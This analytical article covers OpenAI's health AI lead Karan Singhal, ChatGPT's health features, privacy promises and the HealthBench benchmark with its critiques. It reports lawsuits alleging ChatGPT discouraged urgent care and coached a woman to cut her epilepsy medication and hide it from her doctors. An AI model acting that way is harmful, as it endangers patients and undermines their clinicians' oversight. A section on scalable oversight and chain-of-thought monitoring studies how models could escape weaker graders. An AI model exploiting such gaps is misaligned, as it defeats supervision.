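# Karan Singhal on Safely Deploying Language Models for Health Advice

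## Why does Karan Singhal want chatbots to answer health questions?

Karan Singhal leads health AI research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to questions. Hundreds of millions of people ask it health questions every week. Singhal thinks it should answer them, provided that it asks for facts it lacks, sends people to a clinician when they need one, and says when it is unsure. But users and families have sued OpenAI over health advice that they say led to an emergency or a death, and much of the evidence for the benefits comes from OpenAI itself.

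### From Med-PaLM to OpenAI

Singhal came to medicine from machine learning. As an undergraduate he became convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would probably arrive within his lifetime. In *Universal Medical Intelligence*, a February 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he told Nathan Labenz that he saw two ways to make AGI go better, which were to work on safety or to work on benefits. Healthcare looked like the most obvious benefit. He switched to healthcare full time in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because he thought people in clinical AI had not noticed how much LLMs could already do.

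At Google, Singhal helped build Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, LLMs for medical questions. Researchers at the time mostly tested such models on multiple-choice medical exams, and he describes the Med-PaLM work as a step towards judging the answers a model writes to ordinary health questions. He also concludes from the work that a model that has learned from enough text needs only a little further training on good examples to become a useful medical assistant. In Business Insider's June 2026 profile, *OpenAI’s Karan Singhal on How He’s Driving ChatGPT Health Advancements*, Singhal said that Google has since cut its investment in Med-PaLM because developers favour general-purpose models.

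Singhal joined OpenAI in the middle of 2024, when GPT-4o was its flagship model. Labenz recalled that Singhal's former colleagues at Google used to say their medical systems were not quite ready for release. At OpenAI, whether to release was no longer the question, because the public was already using ChatGPT for health. Singhal told Business Insider that he felt a "responsibility" to improve the answers, and he built a research team and recruited more than 200 physicians to help. According to his own biography, Foresight Institute's *Karan Singhal*, he now leads two teams, Health AI and AGI Benefits. The AGI Benefits team looks for ways to measure and increase how much models benefit people, in health and elsewhere.

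### The case for answering

Singhal's premise, in NEJM AI's *OpenAI’s Karan Singal on HealthBench and the Future of Medical AI*, is that medical expertise has always been scarce. He means in rich countries as well as poor ones. In an October 2026 interview, which a Chinese technology site summarised in TMTPost's *OpenAI健康板块负责人：AI医疗健康的上限和下限*, he said that an American patient may wait weeks or months for a specialist, get 15 minutes, and remember six more questions on the way out. His colleague Nate Gross, who went to medical school and heads health at OpenAI, says in *Building AI for better healthcare* (2026), an episode of the company's podcast, that on 364 days of the year patients often cannot engage with the organisations that hold their information.

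Medical information is fragmented. Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that patients have little access to their own records and little control over where they go, while doctors struggle to get records from other health systems. An LLM can read a long medical history alongside recent research in one go, which a busy clinician can't, but only if someone gives it the records. Singhal considers a lack of context a bigger obstacle today than a lack of intelligence, and more a problem of product design than of the models.

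Another reason is that people already ask chatbots about health. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported that OpenAI analysed anonymised ChatGPT conversations and counted more than 230 million people a week asking about health and wellness. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure above 300 million by July, and Singhal repeated that number in October. These are the company's own counts, and the category is broad. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported that users ask between 1.6 and 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance alone, and that others want help with bills or refused claims. Some use it to diagnose themselves when they can't easily see a doctor.

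If this many people will ask chatbots about health anyway, a developer that refuses to work on health leaves them with whatever its general model happens to write. That argument seems right to me for GPT-4o in 2024. It is a weaker defence of what OpenAI has done since, because the company has spent 2026 building and promoting health products and has created some of today's demand itself.

The last step in the argument is about withheld help, the harm that follows when a model or its maker declines to give information that would have helped. Singhal worries about models that are too conservative where doctors disagree. He would rather a model list three to five possible treatments and explain how weak the evidence is for each than give no answer. On OpenAI's podcast, he gave the example of Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya that tried a clinician copilot, a tool that checks a clinician's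 notes during a visit and flags possible errors. He recalled that Penda's team hesitated to run a second study because a comparison group would have had to work without the tool, which they thought was dangerous.

Singhal sees limits to this argument. Labenz proposed "AI and a right to try", which would let patients get unproven treatments that a model recommends in exchange for sharing their results with science. Singhal liked the idea but defended clinical trials as "battle-tested".

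Whether a chatbot's health answer helps depends on what the user would otherwise have done. A decent answer is better than none for someone who has no doctor, but a reassuring answer is worse than none for someone who was about to leave for the emergency department. The count of weekly users includes both kinds of people, so it can't be used to determine whether the tool helps on balance.

### The protective effect

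Singhal wants AI to have what he calls a "protective effect" for every patient and clinician. He told OpenAI's podcast in March 2026 that when he cycles to work in San Francisco, he now feels safer riding beside a driverless Waymo than beside a human driver. He also said studies show that having a doctor in the family protects a person's health, though he didn't name any. He expected AI to provide this kind of protection "in the next six months or so". By October he was calling it a safety net, present throughout a patient's care without constantly stepping in.

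The family doctor is the better of the two comparisons. Gross illustrated how it might work by contrasting a patient who goes through the system alone with one whose spouse used to work in healthcare, carries a clipboard and chases every detail. A chatbot can do a fair amount of what that spouse does, such as explaining a result late at night or drafting questions for an appointment. Labenz described another benefit, candour. A friend of his, a doctor who had had the same cancer as Labenz's son or a very similar one, would say in private what the hospital's doctors seldom would, that an idea made sense without waiting for a randomised trial.

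But a relative with a medical degree can also notice that you have lost weight, raise it when you haven't asked, and call a colleague. A chatbot mostly waits for a question and works from what the user types or the data they connect. Families with a doctor in them also tend to have more money and education than other families, so a study has to separate the effect of the doctor's advice from the effects of other differences between the families before anyone can credit the advice, let alone expect software to reproduce its effect.

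The car comparison is weaker. A driverless car has its own sensors, whereas a chatbot relies on the user to describe the situation. The car also does the driving, while a chatbot gives advice that a frightened person may misread or ignore. A crash is hard to miss, but if someone stays at home with a blood clot because an answer sounded calm, the harm appears days later, outside the conversation, and OpenAI may never hear of it. Singhal's remark was also about feeling safer. Finding out whether people are safer would require comparing outcomes for people with and without the tool.

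### What the Labenz case can show

Singhal most readily cites the story of Labenz's own family. According to TMTPost, Labenz's son was tired and irritable for a long time, AI helped his father see that the illness might be serious, and doctors then diagnosed an aggressive leukaemia. In the February interview, Singhal dwelt on the earlier failed attempts to get a diagnosis, when a doctor saw abnormal blood results and thought they were probably fine. He sees this as the ordinary experience of a patient who has to push to be heard.

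During his son's roughly month-long stay in hospital, Labenz exported the boy's results and gave them to GPT-5 Pro, later adding Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude as they came out. He found the models as good as the attending oncologist on almost everything and better than the junior doctors. The models disagreed with the attending about half a dozen times, usually over something small, such as whether to give electrolytes that day. In hindsight, he thought the doctors had probably been right in about two-thirds of those cases, and that their advantage came from being able to see the boy's colour and how he was breathing.

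An anecdote like this can show that something is possible and suggest how it works. Here a layman followed a complicated treatment closely and took real comfort from understanding it. The anecdote can't show how often that happens, and Labenz is far from a typical user. He hosts an AI podcast, checked three companies' models against each other, and had specialists on hand who could overrule all three. He also pointed out that his son's cancer was not especially rare and had a well-established treatment. So the case supports using AI alongside good doctors, but it provides much less evidence about patients with no doctor, the group the argument from scarcity depends on most.

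Two lawsuits, however, allege that ChatGPT's health advice harmed users. A Florida man, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI in July 2026, claiming that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports an October lawsuit by the family of a woman with epilepsy. According to TMTPost, the family says GPT-4o guided her in cutting her medication step by step and advised her to hide it from her doctors. Singhal hears from grateful users, as he did from Labenz one Thanksgiving, but users who were harmed may go to a lawyer instead. These lawsuits are allegations and can't establish a rate of harm, just as Labenz's story can't establish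 a rate of benefit, but they show that not every account is like his.

### How he wants to release it

Singhal has built a specialised medical model but no longer thinks that is the right approach. In the interview that TMTPost summarised, he argued that a smaller model trained only for medicine would soon fall behind the general ones, so OpenAI puts specialised health training inside its general models to get the benefits of both. He says the company now does this at every major stage of training. General models are also practical because people ask about their health in the middle of asking about something else. OpenAI learned this from ChatGPT Health, the feature for connecting medical records and health apps that it announced in January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. Among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside that space. In July OpenAI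 ended the separation, renamed the feature Health in ChatGPT and opened it to adults in the United States.

Singhal's first goal is universal access to medical expertise. He told The Cognitive Revolution that ChatGPT Health would give everyone free, unlimited use of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The July release did include the free plan, but free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying customers got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest health model. OpenAI defends this by saying that Instant had matched its best reasoning models of the time on its hardest health tests, but paying customers still get a better model.

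Singhal said in February that ads were not coming to ChatGPT Health and that OpenAI had no plans for them "right now", because he wanted to keep the health work clearly separate from the company's other incentives. He also said OpenAI would not train its foundation models, the large general models underneath ChatGPT, on any data that users connected. He thought the models were good enough without it, and that people would get more from the tool if they did not have to give up privacy to make it useful.

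The company's promises have since changed. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* ruled out training on any conversation in the separate health space. The July post ruled out both training and ad targeting for connected records and for conversations that use them, whatever the user's settings. On 19 November, OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) narrowed the July promise. OpenAI still does not train on synced records or use them to target ads, but it may now use conversations that refer to them to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. The notice also drops the explicit promise about ad targeting for those conversations.

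Singhal's promise about the data people connect still literally holds. But a conversation about a blood test tends to include the results, and OpenAI's stated reason for the change, making ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant", is hard to reconcile with his view that it hardly needed such material. In Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?*, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, had warned that such promises have weak legal backing. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to healthcare providers and insurers, and the country has no general privacy law covering other companies. Users therefore depend heavily on OpenAI's own policy, which changed within four months.

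Singhal says that everything in medicine has to move at the pace at which people come to trust it. This is most visible in his approach to institutions. OpenAI launched its hospital product with eight hospitals, and he talks about the slow work of showing clinicians how to fit a tool into their day. ChatGPT Health also kept a waiting list for more than five months. Ordinary ChatGPT had no such limits, and hundreds of millions of people used it for health before most of them could connect their records. Trust is also an awkward guide to pace, because people can come to trust a system faster than it deserves.

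### Health as a place to do safety research

Singhal also took the job because health offered a real problem on which to study alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He told The Cognitive Revolution that around 2024 much of the ambitious alignment work used toy settings or maths problems. In his view, working on health gave researchers real users, quicker feedback on whether a method worked, and a reason for the company to care about the results that year.

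It also offered an early version of a problem that alignment researchers expect to get worse. The problem, which they call scalable oversight, is how people can supervise a system that is better than they are at the task. OpenAI's physicians compare and criticise the models' answers, and the company uses their judgements in training. Singhal says the models already outperform these physicians in some narrow respects. A grader who is less capable than the model may mark down a correct answer or reward a plausible mistake, and training will then make the model more likely to produce such mistakes.

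Singhal splits the problem into two parts. "Rater scaling" means finding better ways to draw out opinions and values from people, including experts, for instance by having an AI help a physician find the flaws in an answer. "Value oversight" starts from a statement of values, whatever its source, and uses a lot of computing power to train a model to hold to them. He admits that much of value oversight now looks like "humdrum post-training", the routine tuning that follows a model's initial training, but he sees this as an advantage because it resembles how companies will actually build these systems.

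Singhal is optimistic partly because criticising an answer seems easier than producing a good one. He says a model can monitor its own work fairly well, especially when the monitor can read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He has seen no sign so far that more training makes this reasoning unreadable, though he expects that it eventually will.

Health is an imperfect testing ground. It gives more realistic feedback than a toy problem, but a physician's opinion of an answer doesn't measure whether a patient recovers, and physicians disagree. Singhal jokes that five doctors asked the same question may give eight answers. Rater scaling can combine their opinions, but finding out when the combined opinion is wrong requires following patients.

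Singhal told Labenz that researchers don't fully understand how oversight will scale, especially when a trusted but weaker model has to align a stronger one. He sees each new generation of models failing less often while people trust them with more, but he wouldn't predict which trend will outweigh the other.

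## How should a model handle missing information, emergencies and doubt?

Singhal thinks "do no harm" is an excellent principle but settles very few cases. Suppose a parent asks at midnight whether a feverish toddler can wait until morning to see a doctor. Either answer could do harm, and the principle doesn't help a model choose between them.

On these questions, Singhal preferred to start from the judgements of about 260 physicians on particular cases, rather than from rules written from first principles. He told The Cognitive Revolution that such rules are easy to explain, but that nobody can write down in advance what should happen in every conversation. He describes three layers of medical help. Senior advisers give informal advice on strategy. A larger group compares answers, tries to provoke bad ones and talks constantly with the researchers on Slack. A few close advisers turn their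 colleagues' views into tests and training data. OpenAI says its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 health responses.

This approach is less open than written rules, because thousands of separate judgements are harder to read and object to, and the advisers who combine them have a lot of discretion. OpenAI did publish a large set of these judgements in May 2025 as HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria for grading a model's answers.

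### When someone types only "it burns"

On OpenAI's podcast, Singhal said that users often type much less than a model needs to help them. For a message like "it burns", the host's example, he said a model could give some initial information based on its best guess, but the safest and most helpful thing is to ask for more. This is context-seeking, which means asking the user for missing information that would change the answer.

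"It burns" could describe heartburn, a urinary infection or bleach in the eye. Someone with bleach in the eye should start rinsing immediately, so a model can do harm by asking a string of questions before giving any advice. A good reply probably asks one or two questions and says what would make the problem urgent.

Singhal says ChatGPT at first almost never asked follow-up questions about health, but now asks them much more often and chooses better ones.

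Physicians disagree about when a model should ask for more information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements on whether an answer met a given criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall, but in 30.0% of those about context-seeking, the highest rate for any group of criteria. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out information or written ambiguously, but in only 13.4% where the medicine was unsettled, about the same rate as when there was no uncertainty.

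Physicians seem to agree fairly well on how a model should discuss unsettled medical questions, but they give less consistent guidance on how it should respond to a vague message such as "it burns". This is awkward for Singhal's method, although missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in physicians' disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

### Sending people to care

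Escalation means telling the user to see a clinician or go to an emergency department. A model can err by recommending less urgent care than the case needs (under-triage) or more urgent care than it needs (over-triage). Singhal wants to avoid both. A missed emergency can kill someone, while alarmist advice sends anxious people to clinics, which leaves less time for other patients. A model that sent every user to hospital would get a perfect score on a test that counted only missed emergencies.

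HealthBench has 482 conversations about emergencies. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) used the 453 that a majority of physicians had placed in a single category. The physicians judged that 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 depended on facts the user hadn't given. In those 180 cases, HealthBench accepts either a question about the missing facts or conditional advice, such as going to hospital if the pain spreads to the arm. So a model that is bad at seeking context will often be bad at escalation too.

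### Saying how sure it is

Singhal prefers that a model list three to five treatments because, he says, a doctor may present only one to keep the conversation simple. A model has room for the others and can flag the ones with little evidence behind them. He sees this as a middle way between overselling early findings and being too cautious to mention them.

His colleague Nate Gross warned about overconfidence on the podcast. He said many of the mistakes people had pointed out a year and a half earlier were overconfident hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes with no sign of doubt. He wants a model to indicate when it is uncertain and to suggest a test or referral that could settle the matter.

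A list of five treatments leaves the patient to weigh them, whereas a doctor who names one has already done some of the choosing. A weak option can also look as good as a strong one when they are listed together. Singhal doesn't discuss these drawbacks, but they make a list most useful when the model also recommends one option and explains why. Labenz found Gemini quick to take a position and ChatGPT neutral and long-winded. Singhal replied that it was hard to know which was right.

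Singhal liked Labenz's "right to try" unproven treatments but defended clinical trials, and he thinks AI could help patients find them. He says most trials that fail before they finish do so because they can't recruit enough suitable patients, and a model with access to a patient's records could help find a trial that fits. Patients would have to give additional consent before researchers used their data.

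A model's ability to express doubt depends partly on calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. OpenAI could plot this for GPT-4 directly from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer letter on multiple-choice questions. If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time.

Singhal gives two reasons why such plots are harder to produce now. First, people expect more than a multiple-choice letter, and a long answer can be partly right. Second, a reasoning model's reasoning has often committed it to one choice before it gives the letter, so the letter's probability no longer measures the model's initial uncertainty.

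OpenAI instead grades whole answers, including how they express uncertainty, and asks the same question repeatedly to see whether the quality stays high. Singhal calls the HealthBench results promising. But repetition tests consistency, and a model can consistently give the same wrong answer with confidence.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

*HealthBench: Evaluating Large Language Models Towards Improved Human Health*, the paper on the test, describes about a year's work with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. Singhal wrote at the launch that he wanted the test to shape shared standards among AI researchers and give healthcare organisations better evidence, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

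According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of the conversations from physicians' specifications, and OpenAI filtered them for realism before physicians wrote the criteria. Others came from people trying to make models fail. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test that anyone can run, gives the number of conversations in each of the seven themes:

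| Theme | Conversations | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fits local diseases and resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Admits doubt where there is some |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Suits a layperson or a clinician |
| Context-seeking | 594 | Asks for missing facts |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Escalates when needed, and only then |
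| Health data tasks | 477 | Handles notes and records accurately |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives the right amount of detail |

There are 48,562 rubric criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Each is a statement about an answer, worth between −10 and +10 points, that another model, GPT-4.1, marks as met or not met. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by all the positive points available.

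Here is an invented set of criteria for "it burns":

- Asks where it burns and for how long (+8)
- Names warning signs that need urgent care (+6)
- Gives some first information (+4)
- Asserts a firm diagnosis (−7)

The maximum score is 18 points. An answer that meets every criterion except the first, including the one that loses points, gets 6 + 4 − 7 = 3 points, or 17%. An answer that only asks the question gets 8 points, or 44%. An answer that names warning signs and gives information without asking anything gets 10 points, or 56%. A model can therefore make up for a missing question with more information, even though Singhal considers the question the most important part.

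Heavy penalties can stop a response from scoring well when it leaves out an urgent step. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their employer's medical assistant, DR. INFO. A clinician wrote that a patient with haemophilia was still bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure. The assistant earned 7 points for recommending fluids, but it didn't tell the clinician to call for help, so it missed 10 available points and received a 10-point penalty. Its total was −3 out of a possible 25, which counted as a score of zero.

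OpenAI also released two subsets. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses 34 criteria for critical behaviours that several physicians had agreed on. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations on which models from several companies did badly.

### What the models scored in 2025

A chart from OpenAI gives these percentages for three of its models, of which o1 and o3 are reasoning models:

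| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |

The nearest competitors were xAI's Grok 3 at 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 at 52%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

The main score nearly doubled from GPT-4o to o3, but the Consensus score rose by only four points. GPT-4o already met most of the criteria that physicians agreed were critical, so much of o3's gain in the main score must have come from criteria specific to each conversation. The four-point rise still matters, because o3 failed about a third fewer of the critical criteria.

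Models remained weak at asking for missing context. Inspect Evals lists this and emergency recognition among the persistent problems, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) calls both behaviours unreliable. A HealthBench run in *Health-SCORE* (2026) suggests that the problem persisted after o3. Without extra guidance, GPT-5 scored 64% for accuracy but only 23% for context awareness, which covers both asking questions and noticing clues about the user's situation.

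OpenAI also had physicians write answers. They scored 13% without AI and 48% when they could start from the answers of the April 2025 models, which scored 49% on their own. OpenAI warned that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. The criteria also put them at a disadvantage, because 39% concern completeness and only 33% accuracy, so a busy doctor's short, sensible reply loses a lot of points. The 13% is therefore very weak evidence of how good the doctors' advice was.

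### The worst answer out of many

Averages also hide occasional bad answers. Suppose a model answers the message "it burns" five times and scores 100, 100, 44, 100 and 17. The average is 72, but one user in five gets the confident diagnosis with no follow-up question. The worst-of-N score is the lowest score among N answers to the same message, which here is 17.

For HealthBench, OpenAI asked each question 16 times, and TechRound reports that the worst score could be a third lower than the average. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) found a similar weakness with different questions. Its researchers collected ten answers from each model to each of 60 cases, and the expected worst score among five of o3's answers was about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

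Singhal told Labenz that o3's worst performance was "way, way better" than GPT-4o's best. The published figures show a large improvement but don't confirm his claim, because a worst-of-N curve doesn't measure GPT-4o's best answers. If o3's worst answers scored a third below its average of 60%, they would get about 40%, still above GPT-4o's average of 32%. But if GPT-4o's best answers scored a third above its average, they would get about 43%, slightly more than o3's worst.

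Singhal suggested that users with a hard case could ask the same question ten times and have a model combine the answers, or use a product such as GPT-5 Pro that does something similar. For most health questions, he recommended a reasoning model over an instant one. People on the free plan, who got an instant model in July, are less able to follow that advice.

### What critics say about the test

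The main published criticism of HealthBench is that it treats physicians' opinions as the standard. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that this can build regional habits and personal quirks into the benchmark. They say the effects are worst in poorer countries, where local guidelines differ and neglected tropical diseases get little coverage. They propose tying each criterion to a clinical guideline and giving more weight to stronger evidence. *GAPS* (2025) adds that physicians set the points without clearly explaining why one item matters more than another.

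*Position* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It checked the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI test aimed at clinicians' use of models. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89%) had support in an authoritative guideline and 28 contradicted one. If the original HealthBench is similar, its physicians mostly wrote down what was already in guidelines. But the check left out 150 criteria as non-clinical, including those on context-seeking. Guidelines may answer the criticism well for drug doses but poorly for deciding when a chatbot should ask a question.

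Using a model as the grader is another weak point. Singhal says the grader did a better job than the average physician. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 out of 1 on a measure that averages how well it identifies met and unmet criteria. Physicians compared with one another scored from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. So the grader is about as good as a physician at this task, but physicians aren't very consistent at it.

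Changing the grader affects the scores more than the ranking. *Health-SCORE* reached the same conclusions with o3 as the grader as it did with GPT-4.1, although both are OpenAI models. When Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini to grade 250 conversations, o3's score fell from 60% to 51%. On the Consensus subset, o1's error rate rose from 8% to 20%, and the rates for models from Anthropic and Google also rose sharply. The ranking on the main test stayed mostly the same. HealthBench is therefore reasonable for comparing models under the same grader, but it gives a poor estimate of how often any of them fails.

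*MDIA* (2026) warns of a conflict of interest when the maker of a test also sells models, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's best defence is that it published the data and code, so outsiders can check the results, as Inspect Evals did. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that physician-written criteria were a very good way to grade answers and that his team planned to use the dataset. Singhal also says that OpenAI's models do well on other people's tests.

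OpenAI's physician network helps produce both the tests and the training data, so a higher score may partly mean that the models have learned what these physicians like to read. Publishing the test doesn't solve this problem. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, describes a related dispute over a *Nature Medicine* paper that used HealthBench to compare general models with specialist medical tools. Peer reviewers objected to an "epistemic circularity" because the test, its scoring and the models had shared origins, and the researchers added their own questions. OpenEvidence, whose specialist tool had done worse than the general models, complained that one of its answers scored 20% lower on HealthBench for lacking a particular email header. OpenEvidence has an obvious interest in discrediting the test, but such a penalty would have little to do with health.

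Singhal told Labenz that if a model's HealthBench score goes up and people are using that model, health will improve, and that OpenAI could defend this statement. HealthBench can't establish this, because it grades replies to mostly artificial conversations and doesn't track patients' health.

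## What has OpenAI claimed about its models' health performance since GPT-5?

OpenAI has reported progress on health at successive launches since August 2025, but it has kept changing the measure. It has cited scores on hard conversations, the preferences of a panel of doctors, a count of flagged messages and ratings of "safe". These results can't be combined into a single trend.

### GPT-5 and the launch of August 2025

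OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) called GPT-5 the company's best model yet for health and named health as one of the three most common uses of ChatGPT. GPT-5 scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, up from o3's 31.6% in OpenAI's earlier results, but still earned less than half the available points on these hard health questions.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. In ChatGPT itself, a router chose between a quick answer and longer reasoning, and free users who reached their limit got GPT-5 mini. A free user who asked about chest pain after reaching the limit could therefore get a weaker answer than GPT-5 gave in the tests.

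The post also described GPT-5 as flagging concerns and asking questions without prompting. The HealthBench run in *Health-SCORE* only weakly supports this, since GPT-5 scored 23% for context awareness.

OpenAI researcher Max Schwarzer said at GPT-5's launch that hallucinations had long made language models hard to rely on for important tasks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI's Sam Altman touts benefit of GPT-5 for healthcare*. With web search on, OpenAI found GPT-5's answers about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one. But OpenAI measured this on a sample of everything people ask ChatGPT, so the improvement on health questions could be larger or smaller.

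Another experiment in the post tested more directly how models handle missing information, which matters if, for example, a patient's photo of a rash fails to upload. OpenAI removed all the images from a test about images. o3 still confidently described the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

HLTH (2025) reported that Oscar Health, a New York insurer that tried GPT-5 early, called it "the best model for clinical reasoning". This is a customer's endorsement, which is much weaker evidence than the test scores.

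OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional". It described ChatGPT as a partner for understanding results, preparing questions for a doctor and weighing options. Helping someone weigh treatment options goes well beyond explaining a blood test. Within three months, OpenAI had to defend its distinction between ChatGPT's role and a medical professional's.

### Did OpenAI ban medical advice?

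OpenAI updated its usage policies on 29 October 2025, and people on social media soon claimed that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. Singhal replied on X that this was "not true" and was not a new change to the terms, as Kanchwala (2025) reported in *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions*. He added that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would remain "a great resource" for understanding legal and health information, as Roth reported in *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice*.

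The evidence supports him. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, OpenAI listed no recent change on sensitive topics in its log of policy changes and explained that the update was meant to apply one set of policies to all its products. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that the update mostly changed the wording and that ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request. But the rumour continued, and in January Fortune (2026) still wrote that OpenAI had walked back ChatGPT's ability to give medical advice.

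Part of the confusion comes from mixing up the usage policy, which sets rules for customers, with training, which shapes what the model writes. OpenAI can tell people not to treat ChatGPT as their doctor without making it any less willing to discuss their symptoms. Bloomberg Government saw the policy as an effort to limit the company's liability. That is compatible with Singhal's account, since the disclaimer can be old and still help protect OpenAI legally.

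### When ChatGPT reads the records

Singhal distinguishes between helping people understand health information and giving the advice a licensed professional gives. The distinction is easiest to maintain when the answer is the same for everyone. Anyone can look up the side effects of an antibiotic, but whether you should take it tonight depends on your kidneys, your allergies and your other drugs.

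ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced on 7 January 2026, gave the model access to those facts. OpenAI said the feature was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and suggested using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments or compare insurance plans. It said it had evaluated the feature's model with HealthBench, but the announcement did not include a score.

Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, promoted the feature with a story that is hard to reconcile with those limits. In *ChatGPT Health and what AI can do for a broken system*, she describes being in hospital with a kidney stone and an infection when a resident prescribed the usual antibiotic. She had already uploaded many of her records to ChatGPT, and she asked it whether she should take the drug given her history. ChatGPT warned that the antibiotic could reactivate a very serious infection from a couple of years earlier.

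A pharmacist who checks a prescription against a patient's history does much the same thing. The decision stayed with professionals because Simo was in a hospital and could take the warning to its staff. So the distinction still works as a rule about who decides, but it no longer describes what the model writes. A user with no clinician gets the same kind of personal answer and has to decide alone. A disclaimer does little for these users, who are central to Singhal's argument from scarcity.

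The distinction is easier to keep in ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI (2026) launched for hospitals the next day, because most of its users are professionals. OpenAI said its GPT-5.2 models scored higher than other models on "a subset of challenging health professional workflows" from HealthBench Consensus, but warned readers not to interpret the scores as percentage accuracy. It also said GPT-5.2 beat the human baseline in every healthcare role in GDPval, a test of professional work tasks.

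Consensus is already a subset of HealthBench, and a company that picks a further subset has more chances to find a flattering result, although choosing clinicians' tasks makes sense for a hospital product. Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026) cautioned that clinicians would still have to check the advice of a "sometimes hallucinatory" chatbot for accuracy. OpenAI later added ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for individual professionals that helps with documentation, medical research and questions about care, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches 'ChatGPT for Clinicians' to streamline medical workflows*.

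### Doctors against GPT-5.5 Instant

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that doctors preferred answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, to answers written by other doctors.

Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote replies to representative health conversations. A separate panel then compared their replies with those of GPT-5.5 Instant and older models on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and usefulness for the decision. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant highest across the criteria. It also found that the model less often missed warning signs, failed to ask for needed context or ignored local healthcare conditions.

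This is better evidence than the 13% that physicians scored on HealthBench in 2025. Here the doctors had time to write well, and other doctors, rather than a model, graded the answers. It is good evidence that GPT-5.5 Instant writes better replies to health messages than doctors do.

But writing a reply is a small part of a doctor's job. In a clinic, a doctor can ask for a missing fact and get an answer within seconds, often while examining the patient. Panel members may also have recognised the model's style, and OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether it tried to prevent this. As with HealthBench, the models may have learned in training what physicians like to read.

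The sample is also too small to reveal much about rare, dangerous mistakes. The 3,500 responses include those from doctors and older models. Suppose GPT-5.5 Instant wrote 700 of them and makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 answers. The panel would then have about a 50% chance of seeing no such mistake. If 300 million people each asked one question a week, the same error rate would result in 300,000 dangerous answers each week.

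### A 71% fall from what?

The June post also reported results from actual use. OpenAI runs automated monitors that look for possible factual problems in ChatGPT's health responses, and it said the share of responses with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It described the traffic as billions of messages a week.

A relative fall says little about safety without the base rate, the share of responses that the monitors flagged at the start. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give it. These invented starting rates show how much it matters:

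| Flagged before | Flagged after a 71% fall | Flagged per billion responses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 58 million |
| 5% | 1.45% | 14.5 million |
| 0.5% | 0.145% | 1.45 million |

All three rows would justify the same headline. In the middle one, 14.5 million responses in every billion would still have a flagged problem.

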